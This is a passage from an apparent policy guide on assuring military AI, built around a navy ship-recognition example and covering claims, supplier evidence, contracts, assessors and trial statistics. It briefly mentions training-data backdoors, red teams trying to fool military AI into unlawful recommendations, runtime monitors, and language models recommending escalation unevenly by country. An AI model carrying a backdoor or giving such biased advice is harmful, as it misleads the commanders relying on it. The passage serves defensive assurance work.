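Suppose the fleet in the example can tolerate at most 1 warship in 100 being reported to headquarters as a civilian vessel. The team might consider these three claims.

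| Claim | Can testers check it? | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| The system reliably identifies ships at sea. | No. It gives no error rate, conditions or meaning for "identifies". | Nobody could sensibly own it |
| Within the operating envelope, the model labels no more than 2 in 100 warships as merchant or fishing vessels. | Yes, with images of known ships | The programme's technical lead |
| In the last hour of a six-hour watch, operators correct at least half of those wrong labels before sending the report. | Yes, with real operators at the end of a watch | The commander of the operators' unit |

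The fleet's figure follows from the two testable claims. If the model mislabels 2 per cent of warships and operators correct half of those errors, 1 per cent of warships remain mislabelled (0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01), provided that operators do no worse earlier in the watch. The calculation holds only if testers measure the operators on images that the model mislabelled. Such images are probably hard for people too, so a test with easy mistakes planted in it would overstate the share of errors that operators correct.

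These claims are not enough, because a model that called every vessel a warship would pass the first test perfectly, as would one that always answered "unknown". The team therefore also needs limits on false alarms and on unknowns. It must also state how confident it wants to be in each figure, which largely determines how many images the testers need. JSP 936 requires that confidence to match the risk of failure.

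The directive also tells teams to consider the performance targets of whatever the AI replaces. This is a sensible way to set the AI's target, but the navy may never have measured how often its lookouts mistake a warship for a freighter.

The owner of a claim should have the power to act if the claim fails. The unit commander can shorten the watch, for example, which the technical lead can't. JSP 936 requires named people to be responsible for the factors that contribute to a system's behaviour, such as the correctness of its training data. It also requires a clear statement of who is ultimately accountable in each agreed context of use. RAISOs should not own individual claims because, according to the Ministry of Defence's 2025 report, they oversee governance and are not responsible for system-level assurance.

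Ownership is most fragile when a system passes from developers to an operational command. The outgoing RAISO must check that the receiving organisation has working lines of accountability, and the incoming RAISO must understand and accept the risk. In the example, the person who should own the claim about operators may not be in post when the developers design the screen. The ministry expects such transfers to become more common.

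### The American preparation phase

Kapusta and colleagues cover much of the same ground in "prepare for assurance", the first phase of their April 2025 framework. Its eight steps take a team from an initial plan to protocols for the system's years in service:

1. Start the assurance plan, with objectives, resources and a timeline.
2. Describe the mission need and the desired end state.
3. Document the system, its expected use, its requirements and its stakeholders.
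4. Identify the AI components, the data and design choices behind them, and the policies that apply.
5. Define the claims that support the top-level claim.
6. Decide what evidence each claim needs and how reviewers will accept it.
7. Complete the plan with activities, roles and schedules.
8. Write the protocols for monitoring, modification, incidents and reassessment.

The American framework centres on claims, whereas JSP 936 works through requirements and performance targets and mentions claims only in passing. Under the American framework, but not JSP 936, the team decides how reviewers will accept the evidence before that evidence exists. This makes it harder to lower the standard later, when the schedule is tight and the results are disappointing.

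The American framework sets no risk thresholds and assigns no roles, leaving both to the organisation that adopts it. JSP 936 gives much better guidance on who must approve a system, but the framework is better at defining exactly which claims approvers should be asked to accept. A British team could use both. Kapusta and colleagues say that practical use will require more detail, and they describe no project that has completed the eight steps, so the phase remains a *recommended* practice.

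### How scoping fails

Teams are probably most often tempted to test only the model and treat the result as an assessment of the whole system, because a model is easy to test at a desk. In the example, the supplier could show that the model meets its 2 per cent limit and stop there, without anyone examining how salt spray affects the lens, how much detail is lost when the satellite link compresses the image, or how well the operator performs in the sixth hour on watch. JSP 936 requires teams to analyse the differences whenever they demonstrate performance somewhere other than in the final system. But a team that has drawn the boundary around the model will not consider the final system, so it will not analyse those differences.

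Uses also spread after approval. Suppose another ship's crew begins using the contact reports to decide which vessels to track with its missiles. The software is unchanged and the model still meets its claim, but an unarmed observation tool now contributes to the use of force under a rating given for a different use. JSP 936 requires a fresh look at human control and accountability when the context of use changes, and Kainos's warning about added uses supports this. Both depend on somebody noticing the change, and the vessel's programme team might not hear about it for months. A plain statement on every report that the labels are not for targeting would be a simple safeguard.

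Scoping misses tools that nobody has registered. In November 2026, Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that, according to the result of a freedom of information request, the ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This is consistent with a written answer to Parliament from April, in which the Ministry of Defence (2026) said that officials may use approved AI tools to help draft policy and legislation but remain responsible for the results.

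The disclosure shows a gap in central records about one kind of office work. It does not show that the ministry has lost track of AI in weapons, sensors or other fielded systems, which the defence organisations track through their own governance. It also does not show that AI introduced an error into any policy, that staff fail to check their drafts, or that individual teams keep no records. Some documents do disclose their use of AI. The foreword to JSP 936 says AI helped to produce it, and the 2025 report on RAISOs acknowledges using AI for spell checks and summarisation.

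But a label informs only the readers of that one document. If an approved tool proved faulty, the ministry would have no central list of the policies written with its help. The exemption for office tools makes this more serious, because it applies only when the resulting material is low-risk. If nobody tracks the use centrally, the official drafting the material probably makes that judgement.

Risk tiers can also be too vague to guide effort. JSP 936 requires the senior owner of a "medium or high risk" project to inform the RAISO, but neither term appears among its five ratings. "Moderate" presumably counts as medium, but a project owner could read it otherwise and fail to do so. More importantly, the ratings mainly determine who approves a system and give little guidance on how much evidence that person should see. The directive calls for confidence "commensurate" with the risk, which two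 competent teams could interpret very differently.

The Ministry of Defence acknowledges part of the problem in its 2025 report, where it describes its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage" and its work to turn high-level policy into guidance for specific uses as unfinished. One remedy would be to set the minimum evidence required for each rating. A minor system might need only a completed model card and the supplier's test results, while a major one would also need independent tests on unseen data and trials with real operators. Project teams would then know from the start what evidence they had to pay for, and an approving official could see at once what was missing.

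## Getting evidence from suppliers

Once a team has written its claims, it needs evidence for them, and the supplier usually holds much of it. In the uncrewed patrol vessel example, the company that built the ship-recognition model has the training images, its own test results and the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training and uses to label images). The navy has pictures from earlier patrols of the strait and intelligence on how hostile crews disguise their ships.

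Each side has good reasons not to share. The supplier wants to protect its trade secrets. An official told the Alan Turing Institute, which interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia in 2023, that concerns about copyright and intellectual property also stop suppliers from being fully open about their training data. The navy's pictures may be classified, and if a list of the disguises it can recognise leaked, hostile crews would know which ones to stop using.

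Even an honest supplier can mislead a buyer when the two can't compare data. Suppose the supplier tests the model on 1,000 images of ships, half of them warships. The model recognises 95 per cent of the warships and wrongly labels 5 per cent of the other ships as warships, so 95 per cent of its warship labels are correct. But in the strait where the navy will use the model, only 20 ships in every 1,000 are warships. With the same error rates, the model would correctly flag 19 of them and raise 49 false alarms among the other 980 ships, so only 28 per cent of its warship labels would be correct (19 ÷ 68). The supplier's figure was accurate for its test images, but the supplier didn't know how rare warships are in the strait, which the navy may keep secret.

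Better mission data would help. In August 2026 Britain signed a partnership that will let it train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, as Cole and Wilkinson report in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). The ministry must still decide which suppliers may see this data, and on what terms.

### Model cards and system cards

Model cards are short records of a model's purpose, performance and limits. Developers already know the format, and the standard layout makes models easy to compare. But the cards rarely separate claims from evidence, and one official told The Alan Turing Institute that people can "just write down an opinion" on them. Suppliers also tend to use them to sell the product. Some software fills in the cards automatically, which saves time but means developers don't have to think about what else the customer ought to know.

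A model card also leaves out the rest of the system. For example, the patrol vessel's screen hides the labels in fog, but this safeguard is not part of the model. A system card covers all the models and other components in the final system. In 2023 there was little agreement on what a system card should contain. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 was long and free-form, and a reader of such a document can easily find the evidence convincing without noticing what is missing. A fixed template makes omissions easier to notice because unanswered questions are left blank.

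The Alan Turing Institute proposed such a template for UK national security in January 2024. Each of its six parts has one column for instructions and another for evidence. The last column of this table applies the template to the patrol vessel.

| Part | Fields | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | System name, description and version; mission uses and how heavily the organisation relies on them; who completes the card and who assesses it; suppliers and contacts; licence; main findings, with optional red, amber or green ratings; dates of the next update and review | Headquarters relies on the vessel for most sightings at the northern entrance |
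| Mission and legal compliance | Users, frequency, purpose and prohibited uses; effects on staff and existing processes; alternatives that don't use algorithms; legal basis; details of the licence or purchase | No use of labels for targeting; comparison with lookouts on a crewed boat |
| Supply chain | Who led each stage of development, with a contact at each organisation; origin of the data, hardware, computing power, models and assembled system; supply-chain risk assessment | Who took the training photographs and who labelled them |
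| Performance and security | Results at different decision thresholds; reasons for the choice of metrics and breakdowns; performance on unfamiliar inputs; incident rates in live use; security standards, attack tests, data hosting and remaining risks | Error rates by ship class, distance and visibility |
| Ethics | How the team dealt with fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy | Harm to fishing crews from wrong labels |
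| Continuing requirements | Users' skills and training; monitoring, error reporting and plans to limit harm; timetables for system updates and card reviews | A revised card with every new version of the model |

The customer completes the part on mission and legal compliance without the supplier, which can't be expected to know the legal basis for a patrol. The supply-chain part depends most on the supplier's cooperation. Ideally, at least one person at the supplier has a security clearance, so the two sides can discuss a sensitive use openly. Officials can add reports of their own site visits and check whether the supplier's other customers pose a security risk. If the supplier can't or won't explain where something came from, and the contract doesn't compel it to, the customer has to fill in what it can and decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

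One official asked whether a supplier's refusal to reveal the source of its training data should be a red flag in defence. For a system with a high risk rating, it probably should be, because tampering with the data can plant a backdoor in the model that ordinary testing is unlikely to trigger.

The security fields are the least developed. Suppliers can cite compliance with international standards, but many of these were still drafts in 2023, and one official said the necessary tools required "way, way more research". The ethics fields use GCHQ's list of challenges because the national security agencies had not yet agreed on final principles. A defence organisation could substitute the five principles in JSP 936.

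A supplier also needs to know what evidence the customer will accept. A single checklist of tests would make systems easy to compare, but it would work poorly for fairness and explainability and might not fit a particular use. Letting suppliers choose their own methods would suit each system better but leave them unsure what to submit. As a compromise, the institute proposes a short list of approved methods, with advice on choosing between them and some completed cards as examples. It tested the framework only on hypothetical cases and urged agencies to try it on real ones, so the template is a *recommended* practice.

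The UK's Defence AI Centre has since published its own templates in the *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. *AI and Defence*, a summary by Whittaker from the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the model card as a short document covering a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. Teams update it as the model changes, which gives them a record to audit and makes the model easier to reuse. Data cards and system cards accompany it, and the system card is meant to be the "single source of truth" about system-level risks and the system's operating environment.

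The handbook also recommends activities and sets out who should do them, what evidence they require and how to escalate a problem from developers to the project's senior owner, the RAISO and the wider organisation. Suppliers don't have to appoint a RAISO, though Whittaker expects them to need someone in a similar role. The section on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

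CSIS reports that teams across UK defence now use the centre's model card, so this practice is *used*. But the cards use different terms to describe systems, and CSIS wants a shared vocabulary so that buyers can compare them. Suppliers also have trouble finding out how the ministry will judge their risks. The training card *Supporting Resources* states that Part 2 of JSP 936, the ethical risk toolkit, is not publicly available, and tells project teams to ask their contact at the ministry or Dstl for access. A start-up seeking its first defence contract may not have one.

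Bailo, the GCHQ repository, includes technical and policy assessments in the process of storing a model. For the ship model, a technical reviewer might ask whether the test results support the stated error rate, and a policy reviewer might ask whether the organisation's rules permit the intended use. Splitting the review is sensible because few people could answer both questions well. GCHQ has put the software on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, so other organisations can examine it.

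Bailo's reviewers still depend on what the card's author chose to write. The Alan Turing Institute recommended extending platforms like Bailo to system cards, with separate workspaces where suppliers and agencies could complete, edit and review the cards. That would help with third-party AI, where no single organisation can fill in the whole card.

### What the contract must secure

Suppliers have little reason to volunteer bad news, and one lawyer interviewed by the institute concluded that "contract is king". In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin argue more broadly that a state can use procurement to turn its legal obligations and ethical principles into duties for a supplier, because the contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is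 accountable for which failures.

Goussac and Boulanin want states to start before the contract, by writing testable requirements and publishing what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documents and test protocols. A company could then design its product to meet those expectations instead of paying to alter it later. Their argument about what contracts could do is persuasive, but they don't show that contracts are doing it, and they found it difficult to establish how states that are speeding up procurement apply their commitments in practice.

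Since April 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence has had a three-month route for buying software and AI, according to CSIS. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. Three months leaves little time to negotiate access to model weights from scratch, so the wording of standard contracts becomes more important.

The ministry's standard conditions, known as DEFCONs, don't cover this well because they were written for patents, designs and technical documents. Another company can often maintain a ship's engine using its drawings and manuals. But the documents for a ship-recognition model are much less useful without the weights, and a new supplier would struggle to retrain the model without the original data. The navy could therefore own all the documents for a model that only the original supplier can repair. JSP 936 says that contracts "should consider"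 access to data, algorithms and models throughout a system's life, but doesn't make this compulsory.

CSIS proposes separate rights over training data, weights, evaluation data, operational data and configuration files. The ministry would not need to own all of them, and demanding full ownership could drive away the many small firms that depend on keeping their intellectual property. An alternative is escrow, in which a neutral third party holds copies that the ministry can recover if the supplier fails or refuses access. The contract should also cover how the supplier uses the ministry's data. If the supplier improves its model with the navy's patrol images, it might sell the improved version to somebody else, so some of the institute's interviewees wanted limits on this.

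The buyer needs the right to run tests as well as read the supplier's test results. The Alan Turing Institute suggests clauses allowing audits and spot checks, including by an independent third party. Inspectors could examine the supplier's intellectual property in a trusted setting without taking it away.

Contracts should require notice before a supplier changes, withdraws or ends a service. Otherwise the navy might test one version of its ship recogniser and unknowingly deploy another. CSIS also recommends that suppliers disclose which general-purpose models and third-party components they build on, and in which countries the computing takes place, both at the start and after any important change. Without this disclosure, the navy wouldn't know if another company's change had altered its ship recogniser.

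When something goes wrong, the supplier should have to report the fault, preserve a time-stamped copy of the system and fix it. Suppose the model labels a warship as a trawler in March and the supplier retrains it in April. Investigators in May would need the March version to find out what happened.

Finally, the contract has to pay for support. CSIS says monitoring and retraining are too often optional extras in contracts, and recommends ring-fenced funding for both. It also recommends exit terms, such as tools for moving the model to another supplier and a right for the ministry to step in if the original supplier can't continue.

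Some forms of dependence are harder to address in a contract. Cole and Wilkinson describe anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch", given Britain's reliance on American technology. Escrow would help if the navy could run the recovered model on its own computers, but would be much less useful if foreign export controls prevented the release of the weights. Suppliers may also restrict how customers use their AI. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* uses a fictional case to show how these restrictions can conflict with operational needs when procurement is fast. A navy should settle permitted uses before signing, because a commander cannot renegotiate them at sea.

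Civilian governments have drafted clauses that defence could adapt. *Legal update no327* from AGS, the Australian government's legal service, describes model terms under which a service provider must get the buyer's approval to use AI, check the quality of its outputs and keep detailed records. The buyer can also ban particular AI systems by name. Amsterdam has drafted terms covering source code, data inputs and explanations of individual decisions. Neither set of terms deals with classified data or an enemy, but they show that the basic clauses can be written.

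### The AI Model Arena

Competitive testing partly avoids the problem of sharing data. The ministry can run several suppliers' models on the same hidden test images without releasing those images or requiring the suppliers to release their training images.

The UK's AI Model Arena is meant to test suppliers' models on a large scale. The Defence AI Centre's November 2025 announcement, *Launching the AI Model Arena*, describes a pilot platform that assesses up to 100 models at once on performance, reliability, robustness and security. Suppliers get feedback, and procurement teams investigate the most promising models further. The project builds on earlier side-by-side tests of several suppliers' models for the Royal Navy. Hogan Lovells reports that the arena went live in March 2026.

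The winning score in a large contest tends to overstate the model's accuracy. Suppose 100 equally good models each have a true accuracy of 90 per cent, and the ministry tests each on 400 images. If their errors were independent, the top scorer would reach about 94 per cent by luck. Models tested on the same images tend to make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Letting suppliers resubmit after feedback makes the problem worse, because they may learn to do well on the test without improving at the task. The ministry should retest the finalists on images that no supplier has had feedback on, and quote only those scores in later evidence.

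Before the arena opened, the Defence AI Centre predicted in its announcement that automated evaluation would ultimately provide "the same insight as more intensive review techniques", but faster. In the same announcement, it said that more comprehensive testing would follow before deployment.

The ministry developed the arena with Advai, a British AI company that describes it as its own "vendor-neutral platform" (Advai, 2025). Advai can be neutral between the competing models, but the ministry should still check whether the company has commercial ties to any of their makers. CSIS wants the arena to become permanent, with secure facilities for classified tests and a defined way for its results to inform monitoring after a system enters service. Until that happens, the arena is more useful for choosing which suppliers to investigate than for providing lasting evidence about the system the navy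 buys.

### Who should do the assessing

Somebody has to check the supplier's evidence and produce more where it falls short. The ministry can use its own staff, hire outsiders, combine the two or send systems to a shared laboratory. The costs in this table are rough judgements based on the people and facilities each option needs.

| Option | Cost | Independence | Clearance | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
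| In-house team | Permanent salaries, even when work is slack | Separate from the supplier, but may face pressure from colleagues who want the system | Easiest | Knows the mission; AI experts are scarce |
| Third-party assessor | A fee for each assessment, plus the cost of arranging access | Strongest if the ministry chooses and pays the assessor | Can delay or prevent access | Can specialise in AI testing; may not know the military setting |
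| Mixed team | Both of the above, plus coordination | Outsiders can challenge the in-house view | Outsiders can work on less sensitive parts | Broadest, if somebody joins up the findings |
| Shared laboratory | High at first, then lower for each test | Depends on who funds and runs it | One secure site can serve many projects | Grows with each system; may miss details of a particular mission |

The main arguments for using outside assessors are their skill and independence. The Alan Turing Institute's interviewees said that agencies were short of people who could review AI from technical, legal and ethical angles, and that review boards might not have time to review every system. One industry expert warned that internal assessors risk "marking your own homework favourably". The institute suggests secondments from industry as one of several checks. These would add expertise, but a secondee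 who expects to return to a supplier may also have a conflict of interest.

CSIS recommends that the ministry buy assurance as a service, under a contract separate from the one for the AI system. An assessor chosen and paid by the supplier has a reason to be lenient. An assessor hoping for repeat work from an impatient programme team might be lenient too, so a part of the ministry outside that team should probably award the assurance contract.

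Secrecy is the most practical objection to outside assessors. An assessor without clearance may never see the patrol images that matter most, and could in good faith approve a model after testing it on unrepresentative data. A mixed team of outside assessors and navy staff would reduce this problem. An outside firm could test the ship model on public images and give its methods to navy staff, who would repeat the tests on classified images. If the error rate doubled, the navy would know not to rely on the public result.

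Cost is another objection, particularly for small suppliers. The institute warned that assurance favours larger companies because of the resources it requires, and the Ministry of Defence's ten biggest suppliers already receive 39 per cent of its procurement budget, according to CSIS. The ministry could pay for the assessment itself, or accept evidence that a supplier has produced for another customer when the intended uses are similar enough. It also tells its organisations to adapt their existing assurance processes rather than duplicate them, which should spare suppliers from proving the same thing twice.

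A ministry that hires an assessor is still responsible for the decision. If it outsources all its expertise, it may be unable to tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one. Goussac and Boulanin likewise argue that procurement authorities need their own capacity to test suppliers' claims. The institute's interviewees generally did not see independent oversight bodies as integral to assurance, although they thought the idea deserved more consideration.

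Buyers also lack a recognised way to identify a competent assessor. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), sets out plans for the civilian market, which CSIS describes as a phased route to professional certification. An £11 million innovation fund supports the roadmap. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium on AI assurance with BCS, the professional body for computing (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026).

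A civilian certificate wouldn't show that an assessor understands electronic warfare or can handle secret data. CSIS therefore proposes a defence qualification on top of the civilian one, and cites Cyber Essentials, a general security certificate that some defence contracts already require, as a precedent. It also wants the Defence AI Centre to publish the minimum assurance needed at each of JSP 936's risk levels. Those minimums should probably come first, because qualified assessors need a common standard to apply.

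A programme that needs an assessor before any of this exists could set candidates a practical test. The navy could give each firm a copy of the ship model with several faults planted in it, such as a tendency to label any vessel with an orange stripe as a fishing boat, and see which firms find them.

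## Testing the system and the people who use it

The navy can use a supplier's documents and contest score to decide which ship recogniser to examine more closely. To find out whether the recogniser will work in the strait, the navy has to test it, first at a desk and eventually at sea with real operators. Each stage is more realistic and costs more than the one before, so finding faults early saves money.

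Two documents cover most of this topic. The first is the US Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook for government teams that run developmental tests, which take place while engineers can still change the system. Operational tests come later, when users try the system under realistic mission conditions. The second document, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), contains 22 practices that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts agreed on in December 2024. The agreement followed nearly two years of unofficial talks, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024).

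Both documents only recommend practices. The 22 practices are not binding and set no numerical thresholds, but experts from rival powers agreed that militaries should test AI in realistic conditions, check that operators can supervise it, and test it again before using it in a different environment. Their agreement makes the advice less likely to reflect one country's doctrine, though it doesn't show that the advice works.

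Testing AI is harder than testing an aircraft, partly because testers have less theory to guide them. Test pilots can fly at a few speeds and estimate how the aircraft will behave at others, because they know from physics where its behaviour will change abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. No comparable theory exists for a trained model, which may fail between two test points where it performed well. The US Department of Defense concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, often by different methods.

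### Checking the data

Testers first check whether the images are labelled correctly, whether anyone could have tampered with the files, and whether the collection covers the ships, distances and weather of the intended mission. If every picture of a hostile frigate came from the same sunny week, the model might learn to recognise the light instead of the frigate.

Training a model on too many pictures of one thing can also cause errors. The guidebook calls this "giraffing", after models that reported giraffes in pictures without any because their training images contained so many. A ship recogniser trained mostly on container ships might report them where there are none.

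Synthetic images need their own check. Testers can run principal components analysis, which finds the main ways a set of images varies, on the real and synthetic images separately. If the two sets vary in very different ways, the method that produced the synthetic images is probably flawed. Passing this check doesn't prove that the synthetic images are good enough, because nobody knows in advance which details the model will rely on.

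Data checks can expose a bad test before anyone runs it, but they can't show how the model will behave. They also depend heavily on judgement. The US Department of Defense acknowledges that metrics for comparing a dataset with the expected operating environment are generally lacking, so experts have to decide whether the match is close enough. If they overlook that both the training and test images lack scenes in low winter sun, for example, the model could score well and nobody would notice that it can't cope with those conditions.

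### Testing the model on unseen images

Developers usually set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing. The guidebook suggests dividing this test data further so that outside testers have their own images. A model can do well on familiar images by memorising them, so only unfamiliar images show whether it has learned anything that applies to new ships.

Test images leak into training more easily than people expect. A patrol boat's camera may record hundreds of nearly identical frames of one trawler. If the developers shuffle the frames before dividing them into training and test sets, the model will be tested on images almost identical to some it trained on. Dividing the collection by ship and by voyage avoids this. Repeated feedback on the same test images can also lead developers to gradually fit the model to them, so the navy needs new images after a few rounds. The AI Model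 Arena carries the same risk.

The choice of score matters as much as the choice of images. In a strait where only 20 ships in every 1,000 are warships, a model that never labelled a ship as a warship would be 98 per cent accurate but find no warships. Testers therefore also report recall, the share of warships that the model finds, and precision, the share of its warship labels that are correct. A common combined score, F1, gives the two equal weight, but a navy may care far more about missing a warship than about a false alarm.

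A badly chosen score can do harm before testing begins. The US Department of Defense gives the example of a detector for chemical weapons whose makers earn a bonus for catching attacks. They will train it to miss as few attacks as possible, and it may then raise so many false alarms that troops can't use it. Testers need to know what the developers were trying to maximise, and should tell the programme manager if that differs from what the commander needs.

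Some useful tests don't require testers to know the correct answer for each image. In metamorphic testing, testers change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. A frigate in a mirror image is still a frigate, so a model that changes its answer has a fault even if nobody knows which frigate it is. Formal methods use mathematics to prove that certain errors can't occur. They provide very strong evidence where they apply, but one tool cited in the guidebook verified a network of only 10,000 artificial neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model.

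Software that drafts plans is harder to score, because there is no single correct plan to compare with its output. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, suggests giving such software many tactical problems and checking whether it finds options that achieve the aim with less harm to civilians, such as a smaller munition. Callahan works for Scale AI, which builds tests of this kind and so has an interest in selling them. In one of them, a joint project with CSIS, language models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India, a difference that a staff officer who saw only one country's scenarios would not notice.

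Tests on unseen images can establish error rates for similar images, but not what will happen once a camera, a satellite link and a tired operator are involved. CNAS warns that technical performance measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, and advises programme offices to keep revising those measures with testers and operators.

### How many trials are enough

The navy claims that, within the operating envelope, the model labels no more than 2 in 100 warships as merchant or fishing vessels. Each test on a warship is a trial, and a trial counts as a failure if the model gives one of those labels. How many trials without a failure would support the claim?

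Suppose the model's true reliability is R, so it passes any one trial with probability R. If the trials are independent, it passes n trials in a row with probability R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. To show reliability R with confidence C, testers need enough trials that a model no better than R would rarely get through them all:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Demonstrating 95 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence takes 59 independent trials without a failure, because 59 is the smallest whole number n for which 0.95ⁿ is no more than 0.05. Demonstrating 99 per cent reliability at the same confidence takes 299.

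A single failure doesn't have to end the test, but it raises the number of trials needed, because testers must then add the probability of exactly one failure, n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹, to the left-hand side. The table gives the number of trials needed at 95 per cent confidence.

| Reliability to be shown | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 98% (the navy's claim) | 149 | 236 | 313 |
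| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The team has to choose the number of trials and permitted failures before testing starts. If it discards the results and starts again whenever a trial fails, it will eventually pass by luck.

A small test can also fail a good model. A model that mislabels 1 warship in 100, half the permitted rate, would complete 149 trials without a failure only 22 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 149). In a test of 1,000 trials that permits up to 12 failures, the same model would pass about four times in five, and a pass would still rule out a 2 per cent error rate with 95 per cent confidence. A supplier confident in its model should therefore prefer the larger test.

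The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and 299 frames from one video of one destroyer are much closer to one trial than to 299. A sensible unit is the encounter, meaning one ship on one occasion. Even then, 30 encounters with the same destroyer provide little evidence about other classes of ship. Repeated trials can mislead in further ways when an agent carries memory from one run to the next.

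The mix of trials matters too. Imagine that the navy runs the larger test and gets these results:

| Warship images | Trials | Failures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, no disguise | 900 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Fog | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| Clear weather, disguised | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |

The model passes with an average error rate of 1.2 per cent, but it mislabels about one in eight warships in fog and one in ten that are disguised. The average is low because nine-tenths of the trials were easy. A hostile captain who learned of the weakness would disguise the ship every time, and the navy's error rate would then be closer to 10 per cent.

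Trials outside the operating envelope shouldn't count, whether they are hard or easy. The envelope requires visibility of at least four kilometres, so the fog images can't support or refute a claim about performance inside it, though they are still useful for checking that the screen hides the label in fog, as it should. Suppose 600 of the clear-weather images, none of them failures, came from a harbour where the ships were less than 500 metres away, closer than the envelope allows. Excluding them leaves 350 valid trials with six failures, an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But with so few trials, the true rate could be as high as 3.4 per cent at the same level of confidence, so the navy hasn't supported its claim.

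The safest remedy is to set a requirement for each important condition, but the number of trials rises quickly. Three distance bands, two sea states, and ships with and without disguise make 12 combinations. At 149 clean trials each, the navy would need 1,788 warship encounters. It will probably have to choose the few conditions that matter most, test those properly, and narrow the envelope where it can't gather enough evidence.

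### Simulation, integration and live trials

Simulation can provide thousands of encounters that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage, or too rare to wait for. It is also the only practical way to rehearse some attacks. However, a model may respond to details that people ignore, such as waves that are slightly too regular, and so behave differently in the simulator than at sea.

According to the US Department of Defense, the most faithful simulations run the system's actual software in real time, with realistic sensor inputs and accurate timing. Testers have to validate the simulator against live results. For example, they could recreate 50 real encounters and check whether the model makes mistakes on the same ships as it did live. Matching the overall error rate isn't enough, because the model could make the same number of mistakes in the simulator but on different ships.

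Validating a simulator for one set of conditions doesn't show that it's accurate in others. If the navy has live results only from calm water, it can't assume that the simulator is right about storms. According to the guidebook's summary of official advice on operational testing, simulation isn't yet ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions, and simulators approved for conventional systems will probably need approval again. Engineers can still use an unvalidated simulator to find faults to investigate, but they shouldn't cite success rates from it as evidence for a claim.

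Integration tests check whether the parts work together. Testers should first make sure that the rest of the system is stable and that the model has passed its own tests, then connect one piece at a time. On the patrol vessel, the model might do well with the original images but badly once the onboard computer has compressed them. If the supplier retrains the model to handle compressed images, testers have to repeat the model's own tests, because the new version may no longer be able to do something the old one could.

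Integration testing also covers the safeguards. The guidebook describes runtime assurance, in which a monitor continuously checks whether the AI is reliable and switches to a simpler, more dependable alternative when it isn't. When there is fog around the patrol vessel, the monitor hides the AI's label and the operator has to identify the ship unaided. Testers need to check that the monitor detects fog, that it acts in time, and that an operator who has relied on labels all week can still tell a frigate from a freighter. These tests can show that the whole system works together, but engineers who know it well often run them, so they provide little evidence of how ordinary crews would perform.

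Live trials expose a system to salt spray, glare and other conditions that nobody thought to simulate, but they produce few encounters. If the navy can arrange four separate warship encounters a day, it needs 38 days to complete 149. Most will involve friendly ships, because hostile ones don't take part in trials. CNAS argues that test safety rules should reflect the different risk to human life when a system has no crew, which might allow harsher trials. That is reasonable on an empty range, but an uncrewed boat can still endanger other ships in a busy strait.

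A short live trial is therefore most useful as a check on the cheaper tests. Suppose the desk tests put the error rate at 1 per cent, and the model then mislabels 6 warships in 60 encounters at sea. If the desk figure were right for those conditions, the chance of six or more errors would be less than 1 in 10,000. The navy should stop quoting the desk figure and find out what was missing from the test images.

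### Looking for the worst case

Random trials estimate how often a system fails in the conditions that testers sample, but they are a poor way to find the failures an enemy would look for. In adversarial testing, people or software search for failures and use each result to choose the next attempt. For example, if a strip of canvas along the hull lowers the model's confidence, the testers try a longer strip.

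Callahan proposes that specialist "red teams", groups that play the opponent, try to fool military AI into making recommendations that would break the law of armed conflict. Callahan also suggests turning the results into a guide to the system's weaknesses for its operators. An operator who knows that canvas can hide a warship's outline has a reason to check more carefully. The guide would need protection, since it would be just as useful to the enemy.

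Under the 22 practices, red teams should also challenge the reasoning behind the system's design and use. For example, they could ask why the navy expects an operator to notice a wrong label at all. This needs no special software and might save the cost of a trial.

Adversarial tests can prove that a failure exists, but they can't measure how often it will occur in service. If a red team finds 40 ways to fool a model in a week, that count can't be converted into a failure rate. A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret, because the model may be robust, or the team may have had only two days, no access to the model's internal workings and little experience of ships. The test report should record the team's time, access and skills so that readers can judge how much weight to give a lack of findings.

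### What experiments on operators have found

The fleet's target of 1 error in 100 depends on operators correcting half of the model's wrong labels. Automation bias (relying on a machine too much) or algorithm aversion (rejecting its advice even when it is right) could prevent this. Commentators on military AI have worried mostly about automation bias, but experiments have found both.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an answer that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change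 their initial answer.

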